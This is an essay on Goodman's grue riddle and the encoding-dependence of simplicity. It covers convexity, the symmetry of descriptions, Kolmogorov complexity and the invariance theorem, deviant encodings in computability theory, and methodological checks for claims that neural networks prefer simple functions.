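Grue is not convex in a space with hue, measured in degrees around the colour wheel, on one axis and the date of first examination on the other. Green lies around 120° and blue around 240°. An emerald examined before t with a hue of 120° is grue, and so is one examined after t with a hue of 240°. An object halfway between them has a hue of 180°, which is cyan. It is neither green nor blue, so it is not grue. Green is convex because it covers the same band around 120° at every date.

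Suppose the colour wheel is reversed for everything first examined after t, so that a hue of h degrees becomes 360 − h. Grue things then lie around 120° at every date, while green things jump from 120° to 240° at t, so grue is convex and green is not. The reversal preserves the distance between any two items first examined on the same side of t. Every comparison people can make before t therefore gives the same result in both spaces, and only comparisons between earlier and later items differ. Gärdenfors can reply that distances in a conceptual space come from what people find similar, so theorists can't choose them freely. This is Quine's answer again, and it has the same difficulty with t.

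Scorzato combines Gärdenfors's idea with a requirement about measurement. A theory must list quantities that we can measure directly, and each measurement must have a central value and a convex error bar. Suppose an emerald was first examined close to t, on a date uncertain by a day. Its hue is still 120° give or take a few degrees, but its reversed hue is either about 120° or about 240°, so the error bar consists of two separate intervals and isn't convex. Scorzato then defines a theory's complexity as the minimum over all logically equivalent formulations that predict measurements with the same precision. On this definition, Ξ = 0 is an acceptable reformulation only if Ξ is measurable in the required way.

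This reply is stronger than the purely geometrical one because whether an instrument can measure something is partly a fact about the world. It excludes some re-encodings more easily than others. The reversal of the colour wheel has a jump at t, but y′ is a smooth function of x and y, so an error bar around each measurement still gives a single interval for y′. Convexity alone does not exclude y′, so the reply has to rely on the requirement of equal precision. Far from t, the reversed hue also has a single error bar, and Scorzato says that the obstacles to measuring grue may then be practical. He defends the solution as a description of how scientists choose theories, because he thinks that demanding proof of its future success would return us to Hume's problem.

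### When the symmetry is exact

Norton challenges the symmetry between green and grue. Goodman's argument works against every theory of induction only if that symmetry is perfect. Norton compares this with physics, where two descriptions that differ only in notation count as describing the same facts. For example, adding a constant to the Newtonian gravitational potential everywhere doesn't change any planet's motion. Likewise, if every length doubled overnight and all related physical quantities changed to match, nobody could detect the change.

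Suppose first that somebody has rewritten all of science in grue terms, so that the symmetry is perfect. "All emeralds are grue" then plays exactly the role in the new science that "all emeralds are green" played in the old one. The two may well describe the same facts in different notation. If they differ in some further way, nobody can express the difference, so we should not expect a theory of induction to detect it.

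Usually, though, the symmetry between green and grue is imperfect. Traces of chromium or vanadium give emeralds their colour, and chemists know how these atoms absorb light. The prediction that emeralds will be blue after t, while everything else keeps its usual colour, conflicts with that knowledge. A theory of induction can use such facts to prefer green. Norton concludes that Goodman's argument defeats only theories that cannot use them, such as the rule that "some As are B" confirms "all As are B" for any predicate B.

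A defender of grue could give the chemical facts grue versions too, for example by saying that chromium absorbs light one way in emeralds examined before t and another way in the rest. By Norton's reasoning, someone who keeps making such changes will either stop somewhere and conflict with the remaining facts, or change everything and end up with another notation for the same science. This doesn't explain why agreement with the rest of our knowledge is a good guide to the future, which Norton leaves to the old problem of induction.

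His distinction also applies to the press and lamp records of the parity problem. The two records are symmetrical when fair coin flips decide the presses, but rare presses make the data asymmetrical. Grue is harder than either case because no data can separate c from d until after t.

### How far the parallel with networks goes

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* compares Goodman's problem with a puzzle about deep networks. An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a network mislabels it. Researchers attribute these errors to "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the labels but make no sense to people. Asking whether a network should rely on these features is like asking which predicates are projectible. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can already test non-robust features on altered photographs,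 but nobody can test grue against green before t.

A closer match is the experiment in which Abbe, Bengio and colleagues froze one input bit during training and let it vary afterwards. The bit s is frozen in the same way, since everything examined so far has s = 0. Suppose a network learns to sort green things into one bin and blue things into another. As with the seasons, the lowest-degree rule that fits uses only the second input. If that input is c, the network will keep sorting by green and blue after t, but if it is d, the network will put blue things in the bin for green ones. The training examples are the same bit strings with the same labels in both cases. Abbe and colleagues did not study colour words, so applying their results to grue is an inference.

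The encoding can also rule out one of the hypotheses. A network that receives only a photograph's pixels, and not s, must treat identical pictures alike, so it cannot sort by grue unless something in the picture reveals the date. This corresponds to Swinburne's observation that people can see green without a clock. A network that received only the output of the device that reports d could sort by grue but not by green.

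A network has no preference between codes when whole items are one-hot encoded, so that each of the four combinations of s and colour has its own coordinate. If it is trained on the two combinations with s = 0, its predictions for the other two have the same distribution, as with the seasons, so on average it favours neither green nor grue. This learner has the same problem as the simple rule that Norton says Goodman's argument defeats. To predict anything about new items beyond how common each label is, a learner needs some preference between codes, which it cannot get from data from before t.

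Entrenchment and encoding both determine which hypotheses come first. But a speaker of English has a definite word that applies to emeralds before and after t, while a network may have no definite rule for s = 1. If s is encoded as 0 throughout training, the weights that multiply it stay untrained, like those for an unseen one-hot item, yet they affect the output after t, when s becomes 1. The network will probably still follow its second input if the trained weights are much larger than the untrained ones, but training does not ensure this.

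Preferring the simple rule also doesn't show that the rule is right. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) uses grue to make this point about Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. In its example, a system learns to select job applicants using twenty years of résumés from a workplace biased against women. A hypothesis can fit those records and look simple while projecting the bias onto new applicants. Unlike with grue, people have independent reasons to reject this projection, and they can change the features or the data.

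An engineer may have good reasons to give a network c instead of d, such as knowing that the camera will record light in 2041 as it did in 2039. The network's preference for the rule that uses c adds nothing to those reasons, because the same training with d would have produced an equally strong preference for grue.

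## Which notions of simplicity survive a change of encoding

The words "green" and "grue" each apply to two of the four combinations of colour and date, and switching between the codes c and d swaps them. A measure of simplicity that gives each word the same score in both codes must therefore give green and grue equal scores. In general, measures that stay the same under more changes of encoding distinguish fewer functions.

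### Every relabelling of the inputs

Suppose a measure C scores Boolean functions on N inputs, such as the 128 strings of seven bits. A *relabelling* π is any permutation of the inputs, and it turns g(x) into g(π(x)). If C gives g(x) and g(π(x)) the same score for every g and every π, then C(g) depends only on t, the number of inputs that g maps to 1.

To prove this, take two functions g and h that each map t inputs to 1. Let π match each input that h maps to 1 with a different input that g maps to 1, and match the other N − t inputs in the same way. Then h(x) = g(π(x)) for every x, so C(h) = C(g).

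The majority vote of three bits and the function that returns the last bit each map four of the eight inputs to 1. There are 4! × 4! = 576 relabellings of the inputs that turn one function into the other, so a complexity measure that is unchanged by every relabelling cannot rank the last bit as simpler than the majority vote.

Relabelling the inputs never changes t, the number of inputs that a function maps to 1, so any measure computed only from t and the total number of inputs N stays the same. Entropy is one such measure, though it is slightly coarser than t because t and N − t have the same entropy. For seven-bit inputs, t has 129 possible values, so a measure of this kind sorts the 2¹²⁸ functions into at most 129 groups.

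Taking a function's lowest or average score over all encodings avoids having to choose one. Relabelling the inputs doesn't change either score, so both also depend only on t. For example, the lowest LZ complexity over all orders of the inputs is 21 for every balanced function of seven bits.

The proof works for any number assigned to a function, including its probability P(f). It therefore covers the earlier result that a network with one-hot codes for whole items can have a low-entropy bias but no preference for patterned functions. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) discusses *exchangeable* predictors, which give the same probability to all sequences with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Such a predictor makes the same forecast after 00001111 as after 10101010.

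For example, suppose somebody draws the weights of a one-hot perceptron with a threshold term at random until it fits 100 training items, 90 of which have the label 1. The perceptron then gives each unseen item the label 1 with probability (90 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 0.89, whatever pattern the 90 items form.

### Smaller families of changes

A measure that separates functions with the same t must change under some relabellings. For strings of bits, three families of re-encodings are useful, each containing the one before it:

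- *Permuting and flipping bits* changes the order of the bits and swaps 0 and 1 in some positions. Seven bits allow 7! × 2⁷ = 645,120 such changes.
- *Invertible linear maps modulo 2* replace each bit by the parity of some of the bits, in a way that somebody can undo. Running parities are an example. With flips allowed as well, seven bits allow about 2 × 10¹⁶ of these maps.
- *Any relabelling* allows all 128! ≈ 4 × 10²¹⁵ rearrangements of the 128 strings.

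The table shows which family of encoding changes each measure survives. As a check, the other columns give each measure's value for the majority vote of three button presses in four encodings: press bits, press bits with 0 and 1 swapped in the last bit, lamp bits, and a relabelling that turns the majority vote into the function that returns the last bit. *Decision-tree depth* is the number of bits that the best decision tree reads in the worst case.

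| Measure | Survives | Press bits | Last bit flipped | Lamp bits | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Any relabelling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sizes of the nonzero Fourier coefficients | Linear maps | ½, ½, ½, ½ | ½, ½, ½, ½ | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 |
| Degree in arithmetic modulo 2 | Linear maps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourier degree | Permuting and flipping | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Decision-tree depth | Permuting and flipping | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
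| Average sensitivity | Permuting and flipping | ½ | ½ | ½ | ⅓ |
| LZ complexity, numerical order | None of the three | 12 | 9 | 12 | 9 |

Permuting and flipping bits preserves Fourier degree because it only renames the variables in each term and changes some signs. It also preserves decision-tree depth, because the same tree works after renaming the bit in each question and swapping the two branches wherever the bit was flipped. Lempel-Ziv complexity can change. For example, flipping the last press bit turns the majority-vote string from 00010111 into 00101011, which has three phrases instead of four.

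An invertible linear map turns each product of ±1 variables into a single product with the same coefficient. A product can be written as (−1)^(s·x), where the string s marks the bits it contains. If y = Ax, then s·x = s·(A⁻¹y), which equals t·y for another string t. The majority vote still has four coefficients of size ½ in lamp bits, although its longest product now has two variables instead of three. Flipping bits as well only changes the signs of some coefficients.

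The decision tree is also shallower, with depth two in lamp bits and three in press bits. In lamp bits, it reads z₂ first. If the lamp is off after two minutes, the first two press bits agree, so z₁ gives the majority. If the lamp is on, they differ, so the third press bit decides the majority, and that bit is 1 exactly when z₃ is 0.

Average sensitivity can change with the encoding. For the parity of three presses, it falls from 1 in press bits to ⅓ in lamp bits. The majority vote has the same average sensitivity in both encodings, but only by coincidence.

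A measure that survives a larger family of encoding changes can distinguish fewer functions. The 256 functions of three bits fall into 22 groups under permuting and flipping the input bits, ten under linear maps with flips, and nine under all relabellings of the inputs. The last nine groups correspond to the values of t, the number of inputs on which the function is 1. A measure that survives linear maps with flips can therefore make only one distinction that t does not. Among the functions with t = 4, it can separate the 14 that are a parity of some of the bits, or the negation of one, from the other 56.

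A complexity measure that is invariant to every invertible re-encoding of the input gives the last bit and the parity of all the bits the same score, although gradient descent on ordinary bits learns the last bit easily and parity with difficulty. Being invariant to more re-encodings therefore doesn't make a measure better at predicting what a network learns. A measure meant to predict this should be invariant to the same re-encodings as the learning algorithm.

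A perceptron with three ±1 inputs, Gaussian weights and no threshold term has a prior over functions that doesn't change when the input bits are permuted or flipped. It can compute 14 functions, which form two groups under these changes. One group contains the single bits and the other contains the majority votes, in each case possibly with bits flipped. All the functions in a group have the same probability.

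LZ complexity can give different scores to functions that differ only in which input bit they return. For seven-bit inputs, the functions that return the first or last bit each score 21, and those that return one of the five bits between them each score 28. A network that draws its weights independently from one distribution is equally likely to compute any of the seven, because permuting the input bits does not change the distribution of its weights. The difference in scores comes only from the order in which the inputs are listed.

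### Rotations and units

For real-valued inputs, the corresponding changes are rotations of the axes. The wave sin(2π(3x₁ + 4x₂)) has the frequency vector (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Rotating the axes to u = (3x₁ + 4x₂)/5 and v = (3x₂ − 4x₁)/5 turns the wave into sin(2π · 5u), which has the frequency vector (5, 0). The length is still 5, but the function now depends on one column instead of two.

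Applying any rotation R to the inputs also rotates the frequency vector k without changing its length, because k·x = (Rk)·(Rx). But rotation can change the number of columns that a function uses and the number of splits that a decision tree needs.

Converting all the input columns from metres to centimetres makes every frequency 100 times smaller but doesn't change their ranking. Converting only one column can change the ranking. For example, a wave with frequency vector (3, 4) has a lower frequency than one with (6, 0), since the vectors' lengths are 5 and 6. Converting only the first column to centimetres turns the vectors into (0.03, 4) and (0.06, 0), so the first wave then has the higher frequency.

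### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity is the usual answer to the charge that simplicity depends on the language. Let K_U(s) be the length of the shortest program that makes a universal machine U output the string s. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c for every string s.

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a short proof. Because U is universal, there is a string x such that, for every program p, U outputs on x followed by p whatever V outputs on p. If p is the shortest program for s on V, then x followed by p is a program for s on U, of length |x| + K_V(s). So K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c, where c is the length of the shortest such x. Exchanging U and V gives a bound in the other direction, usually with a different constant.

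The same argument bounds the effect of re-encoding. Let σ be a computable one-to-one rearrangement of strings, and let V be the machine that runs U and then applies σ to the output. V outputs σ(s) on exactly the programs for which U outputs s, so K_V(σ(s)) = K_U(s). The theorem then gives

K_U(σ(s)) ≤ K_U(s) + c_σ,

where c_σ is the length of the shortest instruction that tells U to run the rest of the input and then apply σ. This is about the Kolmogorov complexity of σ itself. Applying the argument to the reverse of σ gives a similar bound in the other direction. For a truth table, a re-encoding π of the inputs rearranges the outputs in the string, so it changes the table's complexity by at most about the complexity of π.

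This is why a simple change of encoding, such as listing the inputs in Gray code, can alter Kolmogorov complexity only slightly. In general, how much the bound limits the change in complexity depends on how many bits it takes to specify π compared with the length of the function's table. The following table gives the number of bits needed to specify one encoding change from each family.

| Input bits | Truth table | Permuting and flipping | Linear maps with flips | Any relabelling |
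|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 19 | 54 | 716 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 81 | 418 | 19.5 million |

For functions of 20 bits, a linear map changes the complexity by at most a few hundred bits, plus a constant, out of a possible million. For functions of seven bits, the bound is 54 bits plus a constant, out of about 128. An arbitrary relabelling takes more bits to describe than the table contains at either size, so the bound does not limit the change in complexity. This agrees with the relabelling result, since some relabelling turns an alternating table into one that looks random.

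### Why the theorem says little about 128-bit tables

The constants are a further problem for short strings. This Python program prints the parity of every seven-bit string, one per line: `for i in range(128):print(bin(i).count('1')%2)`. It has 46 characters, or 368 bits at eight bits per character, which is nearly three times the length of the 128-bit table. A program that stores any other table as a 32-digit hexadecimal number and prints it needs about 52 characters. Measured by Python program length, parity, one of the most regular tables, is therefore only about six characters simpler than a table of coin flips.

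A more compact language would widen that gap, but the choice of language can also make any individual string simple. Müller takes a string s of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on a natural universal machine. He then defines a second machine that outputs s when its input is 0, and otherwise skips a leading 1 and runs the natural machine on the rest. The second machine is also universal, and the natural machine's programs are only one bit longer on it, but s now has a one-bit program. The same construction works for any 128-bit table, including one made by coin flips.

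If we fix two machines and consider longer and longer strings, the constant eventually becomes negligible relative to the length. But for a fixed string, as Sterkenburg points out, the difference between its complexities on two machines can be any number, depending on which machines we choose. A study of seven-bit functions faces this second problem, because its strings are never longer than 128 bits.

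### The search for a natural machine

The second machine in Müller's example is plainly contrived, and he tried to express this mathematically. It can imitate the natural machine after reading a single 1, but the natural machine can imitate it only after reading an input about as long as s. Müller reasoned that contrived machines are hard to imitate, so a random process in which machines imitate one another should rarely reach them.

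The process is a random walk restricted to universal machines. It starts at one of them, which reads random bits. After each bit, the machine processes the remaining input just as some other machine would process its whole input, and the walk moves to that other machine. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as weights. A string's probability would then be a weighted average over all the machines, so nobody would have to choose one.

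Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed a sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which i random bits turn Mᵢ into Mᵢ₊₁ with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. The walk therefore has at least a 28% chance of following this sequence forever without returning to M₁.

A second proof uses symmetry, much like the relabelling result. Applying the same computable renaming to the outputs of every universal machine gives back the set of all universal machines. If fixed shares existed, a string and its new name would therefore have to be equally probable. But renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up to more than 1 unless they are all 0. Full symmetry on a finite domain still allows a measure that depends on t, but on the infinite set of all strings it rules out any probability distribution.

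Some smaller sets of machines have fixed shares, but someone has to choose the set. If a set works, renaming its machines' outputs produces another set that works, in which each new name has the old name's probability. Müller's example is a box of gas, whose description can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants will face this ambiguity.

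Sterkenburg (2016) likewise finds no principled way to pick out the most natural universal machine. The paper reports that Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s proposed predicting data by giving more weight to continuations with short programs, long saw the dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw. He later accepted that choice as a subjective part of the prior information.

The paper also questions whether simplicity is what makes Solomonoff's method succeed. It rewrites the predictor as a Bayesian mixture, which gives each hypothesis in a class a positive weight and adjusts the weights as data arrive. If one of the hypotheses is true, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities for *any* positive starting weights. Every choice of universal machine corresponds to some choice of weights, and vice versa. Solomonoff's method is therefore reliable because its class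 contains every hypothesis that a program can approximate in a certain sense, and the proof doesn't use the preference for short programs.

Solomonoff prediction depends on the choice of machine and is uncomputable. Its defenders reply that predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations can be used instead. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations do not always converge.

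Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter applies this scepticism to networks. Mingard and colleagues had noted a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff's method and networks with a simplicity bias. Sterkenburg finds their result about LZ complexity interesting, but doubts that a prior which follows a particular compression algorithm stands in for a universal one. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and resource limits. This criticism does not affect the measured trend, only the claim that the trend's resemblance to an ideal method helps explain why networks generalise. Explaining that would also require knowing which kinds of data the bias suits.

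### Reasonable encodings

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, handles encodings by convention. It calls a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which depends on the encoding.

An algorithm can test whether 1,000,003 is prime by dividing it by every number from 2 to 1,000. In binary, the number has 20 digits, and every two extra digits double the number of divisions, so the running time grows exponentially with the input's length. In *unary*, where a number is written as that many strokes, the input has 1,000,003 symbols, and the number of divisions is about the square root of the length. The algorithm does the same divisions in both cases, but it runs in polynomial time on unary inputs and exponential time on binary ones.

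Theorists respond by requiring a *reasonable* encoding, which writes numbers in base 2 or higher and adds no padding. Changing from one such base to another multiplies the length by a roughly constant factor, about 3.3 from base 10 to base 2. More generally, if two encodings can be converted into each other in polynomial time, an algorithm for one can be used for the other by converting the input first. The same problems therefore remain tractable under all these changes.

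Polynomial-time tractability survives a change between reasonable encodings because it ignores polynomial differences in running time. Bases 11 and 420 are both reasonable encodings of integers, and the greatest common divisor is tractable in both, but Charton's Transformers did far better in base 420 than in base 11. Treating reasonable encodings as equivalent is harmless for classifying problems, but it can hide differences that matter for a particular learner.

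### Deviant encodings

Computability theory has a similar problem with more unusual encodings. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works on strings of symbols, so calling a function of numbers computable presupposes a way to write numbers as strings. Some encodings make uncomputable problems look easy. *Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2003) describes encodings that let Turing machines solve the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

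A change of notation can make it easy to decide whether a program halts. Suppose all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A new notation assigns the even numerals 0, 2, 4, … in order to the programs that halt, and the odd numerals 1, 3, 5, … in order to the others. This notation is one-to-one, and a machine given a program's new numeral can tell whether the program halts by checking whether the numeral is even. This resembles an encoder that puts the label in front of the input. The difficulty has moved into the translation from old numbers to new numerals, which no machine can carry out.

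In 1982, the philosopher Stewart Shapiro proposed a criterion for excluding such notations. According to *Relatively Acceptable Notation* (Bazhenov and Kalociński, 2022), a notation is *acceptable* if every function computable in the usual sense is computable in it, and Shapiro showed that this holds exactly when a machine can compute the successor, the step from a numeral to the numeral for the next number. The machine can then translate an ordinary number n into the notation by starting at the numeral for 0 and taking the successor n times. The notation that sorts programs by whether they halt fails the test, because a machine that could compute its successor could translate any program's number into it, check whether the result is even, and so solve the halting problem.

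Bazhenov and Kalociński point out that in some notations a machine can always determine which of two numerals stands for the smaller number, but cannot compute the successor function. It can find a numeral for a larger number, but it cannot rule out that a numeral it has not yet examined stands for a number in between.

Critics argue that a test of this kind makes Turing's analysis circular, because it uses the concept of computation to decide which notations may define computation. Copeland and Proudfoot defended the analysis against this charge in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (2010). A related test, for numberings of formulas, accepts a numbering if a machine can translate it into the standard one and back. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) points out that this works only because the standard numbering is intuitively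 computable. If the standard were a deviant numbering, the test would accept the wrong numberings. Similarly, the speakers of grue could accept every colour word they can easily define in their own terms.

Milder restrictions on encodings do not remove the problem for weaker machines. A *finite automaton* reads a string from left to right with a fixed amount of memory, so it can compute parity but not compare the lengths of two arbitrary blocks. According to *Regularity Preserving but not Reflecting Encodings* (2015), one-to-one encodings that meet a condition called decency can let finite automata simulate every Turing machine that always gives a yes-or-no answer.

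None of these tests excludes any encoding of seven-bit strings, because every rearrangement of the 128 strings is computable with a lookup table. On a finite domain, only the length of a re-encoding's description or the number of operations it needs can separate a legitimate change from one that contains the answer. Lewis's natural properties would provide another criterion, but using it requires already knowing which properties are natural.

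### Three checks for a claim of simplicity bias

A claim that networks prefer simple functions should state the encoding the network receives and the encoding the complexity measure uses, including the order of any list of inputs. In the seven-bit experiments, the network receives 0/1 bits and the LZ measure takes the inputs in numerical order.

The claim should also state which re-encodings leave the score unchanged, so that readers can compare them with the changes that leave the learner's problem the same. When the two sets differ, averaging the score over the changes that don't affect the learner can often fix it. For example, a fully connected network on 0/1 bits doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so an analyst could average the LZ score over all 5,040 orders. The seven functions that return a single bit would then all score (2 × 21 + 5 × 28)/7 = 26, and parity would still score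 91. Averaging over bit flips as well would be appropriate for ±1 inputs, but not necessarily for 0/1 inputs.

The last check is to repeat the analysis with an alternative code that is short to describe, easy to compute, and defined without mentioning the labels. Running parities meet these conditions. The experimenter should change either the network's input encoding or the encoding that orders the list used for scoring, but not both, because changing both in the same way only renames the inputs. For example, if the network receives lamp records and its functions are scored on a list in numerical order of the lamp records, the plot of probability against complexity is exactly the same as in the original experiment, even though the network now favours different functions of the presses.

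Reordering only the list requires no new network, because the analyst can score the sampled functions again in Gray code order. Changing only the network's inputs is a stricter test. A perceptron without a threshold term never computes the parity of seven presses from press bits, but from lamp bits it computes that parity with the same probability that it previously computed the last press. The list is still in press order, so parity keeps its LZ score of 91 but now has the probability that a function with a score of 21 had before.

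Some findings from an experiment can survive a change of encoding when others do not. In Charton and Narayanan's experiments, networks learned the cases of the long Collatz step in the same order when the base changed, but their accuracy changed. Testing only base 24 would not have shown which of these findings depended on the base.
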